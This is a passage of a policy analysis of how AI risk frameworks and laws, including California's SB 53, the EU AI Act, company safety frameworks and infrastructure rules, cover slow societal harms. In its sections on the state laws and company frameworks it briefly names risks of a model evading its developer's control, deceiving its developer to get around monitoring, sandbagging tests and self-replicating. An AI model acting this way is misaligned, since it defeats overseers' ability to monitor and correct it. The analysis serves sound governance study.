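The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users rate a possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Readers used to NIST's documents may misread two of these terms, because in human rights work "scale" means how grave a harm is and "scope" means how many people it affects.

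HUDERIA covers society better than most product assessments because it considers democracy and the rule of law, and its attention to reversibility partly captures how long harms last. But the method is not legally binding and sets no time window. An assessor can estimate how many wrongful arrests a face recognition system will cause per thousand searches without a time window, but the probability that the system will weaken public trust in the police means very little without one.

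Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment goes further than HUDERIA by tying the duration of a harm to legal duties. Since 2019, according to Irigoyen and colleagues, every federal project that automates a decision about people has had to complete this online questionnaire before launch. They count 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. The government's descriptions of the levels combine the size of the impact with its duration and reversibility:

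- *Level I*: little or no impact, usually reversible and brief.
- *Level II*: moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term.
- *Level III*: high impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing.
- *Level IV*: very high impact, irreversible and perpetual.

Irigoyen and colleagues report that Level I requires only basic documentation. Level IV, which they illustrate with parole and immigration decisions, requires outside peer review, access to source code, plain-language explanations, live human override and yearly recertification. Departments publish their results, and the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, can suspend a project that ignores the process. On the three-grade scale, the process counts as "acted on", and it is binding.

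Longer-lasting harms are usually harder to reverse, but not always. A wrongly refused visa may take a week to correct, but if the applicant missed a parent's funeral in that week, the loss is permanent. A small pension error may continue for twenty years, and the government can still repay all of it. An assessor who borrows Canada's levels for another purpose should rate duration and reversibility separately.

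The levels are also less useful for assessing latency and accumulation. They distinguish a brief harm from a perpetual one, but don't account for whether a harm starts tomorrow or in eight years. Because they describe the impact of a decision, an assessor could place a system at Level I if each of its errors is small, even if it makes 200,000 of them a year. The duty also applies only to federal decisions about people, so it doesn't cover software that controls Toronto's water pressure, even if that software could harm the people who drink the water.

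Some binding rules apply because of a system's possible effect on society. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, as Irigoyen and colleagues summarise them, require a security evaluation for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people on a large scale. But the requirement depends on the service's reach, and no one has to forecast slower effects to find out whether it applies.

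### The instruments compared

The table applies the grades to the hardest column, harms that appear more than five years after use. The draft of version 2.0 has no row because its wording may still change.

| Instrument | Whose harm it covers | Wording on time | Grade for a harm more than five years away | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | Individuals to the planet | "Long- or short-term"; no time window | **Estimated**, if the assessor identifies the harm | Voluntary |
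| NIST generative AI profile | Individuals to society, plus the environment | Abrupt or extended; omits speculative future risks | **Named**, for lost trust in institutions; estimated if the user also applies Map 5.1 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Whoever matters to the organisation's objectives | "Time-related factors", from ISO 31000 | **Estimated**, if the assessor identifies the harm | Voluntary |
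| HUDERIA | People, democracy and the rule of law | Reversibility; no time window | **Estimated**, if the assessor identifies the harm | Non-binding |
| Canada's assessment | Individuals, communities, businesses and ecosystems | Duration and reversibility, but not latency | Not specified; **acted on** for lasting harms that begin soon | Binding on federal bodies |

For a company that already uses ISO/IEC 23894, adding ISO/IEC 42005 would widen the second column to include people and societies outside the company's objectives.

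The broadest instruments in the table are voluntary, while the one with the strictest requirements covers only the Canadian government's decisions. An organisation outside that government could combine NIST's list of affected groups with Canada's rule that a worse rating automatically brings stricter safeguards.

### How a distant harm drops out

The words "if the assessor identifies the harm" appear three times in the table, but a distant harm can also be left out of an assessment after the assessor identifies it. Suppose a water company applies NIST's framework to its new control software, and one of its engineers worries that after ten years nobody will remember how to run the plant by hand.

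1. Under Map 1.1, the engineer lists a long loss of supply as a possible impact on the town. The harm now has a name.
2. Under Map 5.1, the engineer looks for a likelihood. There are no incident reports, because no similar plant has used such software for ten years. The engineer writes "unknown".
3. Measure 1.1 starts with the most significant risks and accepts that some "will not – or cannot – be measured", provided the organisation documents them. The company documents this one.
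4. Manage 1.2 ranks risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". With no likelihood and no obvious method, the harm ranks below a password flaw that the company can fix this week.
5. Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the remaining risk to those who acquire the system and to its end users. The households that would lose their water are neither.

The company has completed each step without anyone having to make a decision about the harm. This is the typical failure of general frameworks. They mention long-term or societal harm, but an assessor can follow them without estimating it.

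The framework permits this result but does not require it. Measure 3.2 suggests considering ways to track risks that are hard to assess, and this one has an easy test. The company could switch the software off for one day each year, under safe conditions, and time how long the staff take to restore normal pressure by hand. If the time rises from twenty minutes to fifty over three years, the company has evidence about a ten-year harm with seven years left to act. A reviewer should look for harms like this one, which the assessment names without giving a likelihood, and ask what the assessor could measure now that would change as the harm approached.

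If nobody identifies a harm, the assessment will not even record it as "unknown". Published lists can help assessors identify more harms. Irigoyen and colleagues reproduce a list by Uuk and colleagues of thirteen categories of systemic risk, here meaning risks to society at large from general-purpose AI. The categories include power, democracy, harms to non-humans and "irreversible change", which few engineers would think of unprompted. The water company would still have to work out what each category means for a waterworks, and several will not apply.

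### What researchers have counted

The largest collection of such lists is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Its compilers sort the risks into subdomains such as privacy, misinformation and environmental harm. The best-known coverage figures come from the first version, released in August 2024, which drew on 43 frameworks and had 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains, or about eight, and the broadest mentioned 70%, or sixteen. Both the collection and the list of subdomains have since grown, so these percentages do not describe the present 74 frameworks. They also count only mentions, so a framework that devotes one sentence to environmental harm scores the same for that subdomain as one that requires a full estimate.

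Irigoyen and colleagues list the repository's "timing" field alongside the entity that causes a risk and whether the cause is intentional. The field records only whether a risk arises before or after deployment. A chatbot's bad advice on its first day and a decline in human expertise thirty years later both count as post-deployment, so assessors can't use it to identify long-term risks or work out what share of known risks are long-term.

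In a related pilot, MIT researchers worked with CSET, the Georgetown University centre that runs the AGORA database, to classify more than 950 laws, policies and other governance documents by the risks they cover. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify the rest. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* extends the classification to more than 1,000 documents, using a snapshot of AGORA from 23 March 2026.

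The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the following risks appear in the most and the fewest documents:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
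| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

An assessor can usually test for the risks on the left in a single system before release. Three of those on the right (devalued work, centralised power and environmental harm) mostly affect whole societies and build up over years. This fits NIST's profile, where labour markets appear in the introduction but not in the list of risks. However, the researchers did not code the documents for how long harms take to appear, so the link between slow harms and poor coverage is an inference from the category names. They suggest other explanations, including how long policymakers have been discussing a topic and whether legal or technical tools for it already exist.

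For infrastructure, the most worrying entry on the right is the risk from interacting agents. If two electricity companies each use an AI system to trade power, both systems may pass their own assessments and still drive prices or flows to a dangerous level by reacting to each other.

Most of the documents in these counts are from the United States, and most of those are federal. Many of the documents are proposals that may never become law. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute in force, so heavy coverage of a risk does not mean that the law controls it. The US bias matters particularly for environmental harm, which other governments may treat differently.

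The classification method was tested on only six documents before it was applied to more than 950, and a systematic validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document only uses governance language. If this error is about equally common across risks, true coverage is lower than reported for all of them, but the order of the two lists still holds. If the error is more common for familiar subjects such as security, it accounts for part of the gap between the lists. An assessor can use the results to decide where to look for gaps, but they are too rough to show that a particular gap exists.

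### Whether other rules will fill the gap

An assessor may reasonably leave a harm to another framework that covers it better, but has to look at a country's rules together to find out whether one exists. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for doing this and applies it to the European Union and seven countries: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It evaluates each government's whole "portfolio" of laws, strategies, institutions and guidance, because comparing only each government's best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps.

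In Prabhakar and colleagues' method, the evaluator chooses each score from a set of ordered descriptions and must tie it to a specific provision. The evaluator also records missing evidence and a cutoff date. The criteria include whether the portfolio governs serious AI risks, whether institutions can carry out its commitments, and what protection it gives the people affected. The evaluator records legal force separately from detail, because a voluntary guide may explain a practice more fully than a statute but impose no penalty. The scores assess only written policy, not enforcement or results.

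Another criterion is coverage of the AI lifecycle, from a system's design to its retirement. This is easy to mistake for coverage of distant harms. If a lender's software wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, that person may reach old age without a house to sell, long after the lender has scrapped the software. A law could regulate every stage of the lifecycle and still not cover this harm.

Policies may not last as long as the harms they are meant to prevent. Prabhakar and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked in January 2025, fifteen months after he signed it, and that the EU has already revised the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. NIST wrote its generative AI profile under that executive order. Prabhakar and colleagues also point out that agencies will lack the staff to carry out a government's strategy unless funding continues after it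 is announced. An assessor who leaves a ten-year harm to another framework is therefore assuming that the framework will still exist in ten years and that someone will enforce it. The assessment should name the rule it relies on so that the next reviewer can check whether that rule is still in force.

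## Checking what the rules for the most capable models cover

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed binding rules for the developers of frontier models, and many of those developers publish safety frameworks. These rules impose firmer duties than the general frameworks, but for far fewer harms. Most of them deal with disasters a model could cause by helping with an attack or escaping control. A supplier that complies with them has taken some care over chemical weapons, but a buyer still knows almost nothing about how the product will affect jobs or skills. Narrow systems fall outside these rules, as the next section discusses.

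### One definition in three American laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must meet four conditions:

- *Size*: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion.
- *Single incident*: the harm arises from one incident.
- *Conduct*: in that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
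- *Contribution*: the risk is foreseeable, and the model would contribute materially to the harm.

The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same definition. Older summaries of the New York law may be out of date. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives a threshold of 100 deaths and describes the law as covering developers that spend over $100 million on computing. On 27 March 2026,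 the governor signed an amendment that replaced that text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how the state checks compliance:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it has occurred |
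| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. They must review it at least once a year and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

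All of these are review intervals. The laws require the risk to be "foreseeable" but set no time window, so one developer could look six months ahead and another ten years, and both could comply.

### Which harms meet the definition

Suppose a frontier model gives a terrorist group expert help with a nerve agent, and a single release kills 60 people. This harm meets all four conditions. Now suppose a hospital network uses the same model to direct its ambulances, and 60 people die in one night because the model sends crews to the wrong places. This is also a single incident with the same death toll, but it probably falls outside the definition because the model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and an unintentional mistake is not murder or assault. The conduct condition therefore leaves out most accidents caused by frontier models, including those in critical infrastructure.

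The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents, but not harm that is delayed. If someone releases a pathogen once and 60 people die over the following year, all the deaths arise from one incident. The same is true of cancers that appear twenty years after a radiological attack. But if a model gives bad medical advice to 60 people and each dies in a separate case, none of those cases comes near the threshold.

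A harder case is a model that escapes control and attacks one hospital a month, causing five deaths each time. After a year 60 people are dead, but the laws do not define "incident", so it is unclear whether the twelve attacks count as one. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made it easier to count them together. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it required more than 100 victims. The legislature lowered the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which a court could take as a decision to exclude a series of attacks like this one.

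A slow loss of jobs meets almost none of the conditions. Suppose 25,000 people lose work that paid $50,000 a year as employers gradually adopt a model. Their lost wages total $1.25 billion a year, which is above the dollar threshold. But future wages are probably not "property", there is no single incident, and replacing a worker is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

It is less clear whether the definition covers fraud. A model that runs scams without supervision and takes $5,000 from each of 300,000 people has stolen $1.5 billion. The definition includes theft by false pretence, but a court might see this as 300,000 separate incidents rather than one. If a criminal gang closely supervises the model, the harm also does not meet the conduct condition.

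The duty to report incidents is broader than the duty to assess risks. A "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such reports may eventually show a pattern that no single case would, but they are made only after an incident has happened.

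The coverage table for the shared definition looks like this, again with illustrative harms:

| Scale of impact | Within a year of use | After one to five years | After more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A model escapes control and injures one person: reported afterwards, but not assessed in advance | Reliance on a chatbot damages someone's health: not covered | A worker's skills fade: not covered |
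| Group | A model's advice puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage: not covered | Fewer members of the group reach senior posts: not covered | The group's average income falls: not covered |
| Organisation | An unsupervised cyberattack destroys $2 billion of a company's property: **estimated** | The company can no longer work without the model: not covered | The company's expertise disappears: not covered |
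| Society | A chemical attack kills 60 people: **estimated** | Jobs disappear across an industry: not covered | A radiological attack causes cancers: **estimated**, if the developer foresees them |
| World and its ecosystems | An engineered pathogen spreads worldwide: **estimated** | Later waves of the same pandemic: **estimated** | Many small decisions shift power from people to AI systems: not covered |

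These cells reach only "estimated" because the laws do not set a level of risk at which a developer must restrict or stop using a model. The developer chooses that level in its own framework. The state can fine the developer for breaking its promises, so a strong framework would raise these cells to "acted on".

Officials may later propose changes to the definition of "catastrophic risk". From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk". New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, and Illinois's, which start in 2029, may include recommendations for any change to the law.

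### What the companies promise

The state laws leave so much to the developers' frameworks that the quality of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by reviewers at the non-profit SaferAI, assesses the twelve frameworks that companies had published after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

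The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could write much better frameworks using only practices that existing frameworks already include.

The reviewers scored companies' written promises, not their practices, against a deliberately demanding standard. A careless company with a long document could therefore outscore a careful one with a short document. Companies also don't always keep their promises. xAI, for example, committed to share its evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Outside checks of practice, such as the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, are still rare. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that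 came third with 24%, and the reviewers disclose this conflict of interest.

Several of the gaps they found affect slow harms to society:

- *Few kinds of harm.* Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four areas of risk, usually drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- *No search for new ones.* No company commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that are not already on its list. All twelve score 10% or less.
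- *Little attention after release.* Nine score 10% or less on monitoring for new risks once people are using a model, which is when a slow harm would begin to show.
- *No stated probabilities.* No company states the risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability, so there is no probability to which a time window could apply.

Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are partial exceptions. Meta's list of outcomes to prevent includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which can build up from many small losses. Google DeepMind warns that the theft of a very capable model could have "long-lasting consequences" for society's ability to govern AI. Neither framework includes a general duty to look for slow harms.

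OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually clear about why it leaves such harms out. OpenAI closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same outcome with older tools. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". The loss of manual skills at a waterworks fails this last requirement because it builds up slowly and the company can retrain its staff. A permanent concentration of political power could meet it because nobody could undo the change, but would probably not count as measurable, since no pre-release test of a model can show how power will shift over ten years.

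OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but not "severe" under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of its approach to California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the areas covered, but the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

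Other leading frameworks have also changed. Google DeepMind (2025) had already expanded its account of how it assesses risk, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the reviewers had scored, and the new version drops the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's 34% score therefore applies to the old policy, and a buyer should read the current one before relying on it.

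Under these frameworks, a company decides what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability, rather than forecasting what will happen by a certain date. OpenAI, for example, would halt further development if its models made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months, unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule works whether the capability arrives next year or in 2035. It is much less useful for harms that depend on how many people use a model and for how long, such as a loss of skill among doctors, because the model may cause them without crossing a capability threshold.

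### The EU's broader definition

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar loss, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

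The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rules but not under the three state laws. The European Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold as subject to these rules.

Under this definition, a model's mistakes could pose a systemic risk whether 60 people die in one night or over a year. Even a slow loss of jobs could qualify, if it results from what the most capable models can do and affects society on a large scale.

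The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the duties more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to a slow societal harm, because a campaign to distort the beliefs of a large population can last for years. However, this category would not cover a gradual loss of trust caused by a model's ordinary mistakes.

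Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. A slow loss of jobs therefore falls under "estimated, if the developer identifies it", the same weak position it has in NIST's voluntary framework. The Code also lists characteristics that help make a risk systemic, including speed, cascading effects and irreversibility. Speed counts against gradual harms, much as it did in the developer's formula that added speed of onset to duration.

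The Code does more than the state laws to make developers look ahead. Signatories define risk tiers for each model, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a developer might estimate a 60% chance that one of its models will reach the next cybersecurity tier within eighteen months. A regulator could then ask whether the safeguards will be ready by that date.

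A developer's estimate of when a capability will arrive doesn't include the time between the capability and the harm that follows, so an assessor still has to add the expected delay to that date.

The Code's rules on serious incidents also cover harms that would fall outside the American definition. Signatories should send an initial report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it was involved in a death. A disruption can qualify whether it began with an attack or a mistake, so the rules can apply to an accident like the one with the ambulances.

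### Two reports that include slow harms

Reports that inform policy can cover more than laws do, because nobody has to enforce the reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also labour markets and human autonomy. It found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. On autonomy, it described early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept a system's output. An assessor can still use these categories as reminders of what to consider, but should look for newer figures, because the evidence dates from early 2026 or before.

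The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in China in November, offers a similar classification. Two people from Beijing institutions and one from the University of Cambridge led the work. It divides the risks of frontier AI into five areas: crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophe. According to the report, the first three already cause considerable harm, and effects on employment and education are gradually accumulating. The report defines the frontier by capability, without a computing threshold, and includes models that lead in a specialised field.

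The World Internet Conference report also matches the response to the timing of the harm. Frequent, fast-spreading harms need quick containment. Effects that accumulate need sustained monitoring and early adjustment, while widespread and irreversible harms need testing and capability thresholds before release. This is a better guide for an assessor than a list of risks alone, because it gives slow harms their own response instead of ranking them below urgent ones. Governments are poorly prepared to apply it. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

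The table compares these rules and reports on the harms that the general frameworks also tend to miss:

| Rule or report | Harms it names | Slow harm to society | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Not covered, unless it arises from a single incident | Binding |
| Company frameworks | Usually two to four areas of sudden or irreversible harm | Rarely named | Voluntary in origin; the state laws allow fines for large developers that break their own frameworks |
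| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | **Estimated**, if the developer identifies it | The Act is binding; signing the Code is optional |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunctions and wider social effects | **Named**: labour markets and human autonomy | None |
| World Internet Conference | Five areas, from crime to catastrophe | **Named**: employment and education | None |

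### Whether the thresholds should be this narrow

Narrow thresholds make duties easier to enforce. A 72-hour reporting deadline makes sense for a chemical attack because the developer learns of it at a particular moment. A five-year decline in employment has no such moment, so nobody could tell whether a report was late. Developers can also test before release whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but they have no comparable test for its effect on pensions. They also have much more control over weapons misuse than over employment. They can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but employment also depends on thousands of employers and on government policy.

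A short list may also focus attention. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but recognised that their models might need further legislation later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for future regulation. These laws also don't have to cover everything, because other state laws address different harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

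Critics reply that a framework limited to known, measurable dangers will miss the others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named dangers. A harm that nobody can measure gets less attention, and without attention nobody develops a way to measure it. OpenAI partly answers this with "research categories", where it studies capabilities that do not yet meet its criteria. But the five categories are long-range autonomy, underperforming on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats, and none of them would lead OpenAI to study a slow loss of jobs or skills.

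The duties are also less precise than the figure of 50 people, because lawyers could argue at length over what "foreseeable", "material" and "single incident" mean. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. They do not have to judge whether the thresholds in that framework are sensible, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit every year.

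The plan to gather evidence first will also leave the case for regulating slow harms no stronger in ten years than it is now. California will collect reports of critical safety incidents, which may help it write better rules about those incidents, but the reports will contain nothing about jobs or skills. Bias laws do not fill this gap either. The devaluation of human work and the centralisation of power were among the least covered risks in the MIT researchers' count of governance documents.

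The case for narrow thresholds is strong when crossing one means a developer must stop a release or pay a fine, because the developer needs to know in advance what will trigger that duty, but it is much weaker when the developer only has to monitor and publish. A developer cannot control national employment, but it can count how many customers use its model to do whole tasks without a person, and check whether that number doubles in a year. A state could keep the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk and separately require large developers to publish such figures.

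Until a law does this, a company that builds on a frontier model has to assess the slow harms itself. The developer's published risk summary is useful evidence for the cells on attacks and loss of control. For the other cells, the company should ask the developer for data on how customers use the model, and record any refusal in its own assessment.

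## Assessing narrow AI systems in critical infrastructure

Rules for frontier AI do not apply to the software that schedules a town's pumps, forecasts its electricity demand or times its traffic lights. These narrow systems can still cause large harms, because the size of the harm depends mostly on the service they help to run. So far, narrow AI has killed people on the roads and blocked city streets, but there is no well-documented case of it blacking out a region or cutting off a city's water. The argument that it could is based on how these systems work and on the harm ordinary software has already caused.

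### How a narrow system causes harm

A software error leads to harm most directly when the software controls equipment itself. A sensor takes a reading, the software chooses an action, and a valve, switch or vehicle carries it out, often before anyone can step in. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside marked crossings. The software's error was fatal because the safety driver was looking at a phone and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

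In August 2012, the US firm Knight Capital updated its trading software but left old code running on one of its eight servers. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because the program sent orders faster than staff could work out what was wrong. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI, but an AI system that opens and closes valves could also do a lot of damage before anyone understood the fault.

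Software that controls nothing can also do harm if people act on its forecasts. If the software's demand forecast for a freezing evening is too low, the grid operator schedules too few power stations, and the idle ones take several hours to start. By the time the error is apparent, the operator can only cut off some customers to protect the rest. A person approves the schedule, but this offers little protection because they have no second forecast to compare with the first.

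The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada is a precedent that did not involve AI. Alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working without warning, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their screens were out of date while power lines failed one after another. About 50 million people lost power. The software did not bring down the lines, several of which had sagged into trees, but without working alarms the operators missed their best chance to contain the problem.

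Unusual conditions make both kinds of failure more likely. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI in infrastructure can handle the kinds of uncertainty represented in its training, but struggles with crises and cascading failures outside it. They recommend "bounded autonomy", in which the system acts alone only within set limits. However, people may most need a service when conditions are least like the training data.

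On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that remote workers were slow to answer.

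Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Such a check can fail as a fleet grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a power cut raises requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 160 a minute, and after ten minutes a car that asks for help will wait 40 minutes. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem.

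The taxis had the same difficulty at the same time because they ran the same software. Separate companies can also suffer such a common-cause failure if they share a supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. AI did not cause that failure, but a supplier could distribute a faulty AI update just as quickly.

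Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports a similar warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that advocates AI regulation. The group argues that public and private services depend on a handful of foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build on) and that one attack could spread across several sectors. A narrow product is also exposed if its supplier built it on one of those models, and the buyer may not know this.

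Failures can also pass from one sector to another. In San Francisco, the fault in the electricity supply put out the traffic lights, stopped the taxis and delayed everyone behind them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out that AI helps to run power and communications networks but also needs power, water and communications to work. If a grid operator's forecasting software runs in a distant data centre, a blackout could cut the connection just when the operator needs the forecast.

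### How much harm is recorded and how much is projected

The table separates the AI cases from the analogies.

| Event | Was AI at fault? | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes, along with missing safeguards | One death |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Partly; a power cut came first | Blocked streets in one city |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | One firm lost more than $400 million |
| US and Canadian blackout, 2003 | No | About 50 million people lost power |
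| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Disruption to airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries |

The largest events all involved ordinary software. They are good evidence that a software fault can contribute to harm on that scale, but they don't show how often an AI fault will.

Claims about larger harm from AI are projections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations* (2026) projects that losing some US infrastructure could directly contribute to large-scale loss of life within 48 hours. The Institute is concerned with cyberattacks that use AI, not with faults in narrow systems. An assessor can use the projection to judge how severe the loss of a service would be, whatever the cause, but not how likely a pump controller is to fail.

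The short list of AI incidents is only weak evidence that AI will be safe in more complex infrastructure functions. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, federal agencies found that infrastructure sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. The agencies expected its use in more complex functions to come later.

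### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI that its provider intends as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover payments, although many definitions of critical infrastructure include them.

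Whether a system is a "safety component" therefore decides most cases. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, changed the definition. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property, whatever its purpose.

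The first test gives providers a good deal of control. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the intended purpose, and software intended solely to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. A provider could therefore describe a pump controller as a tool for saving electricity. The second test limits this loophole, because even optimisation software qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that this test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

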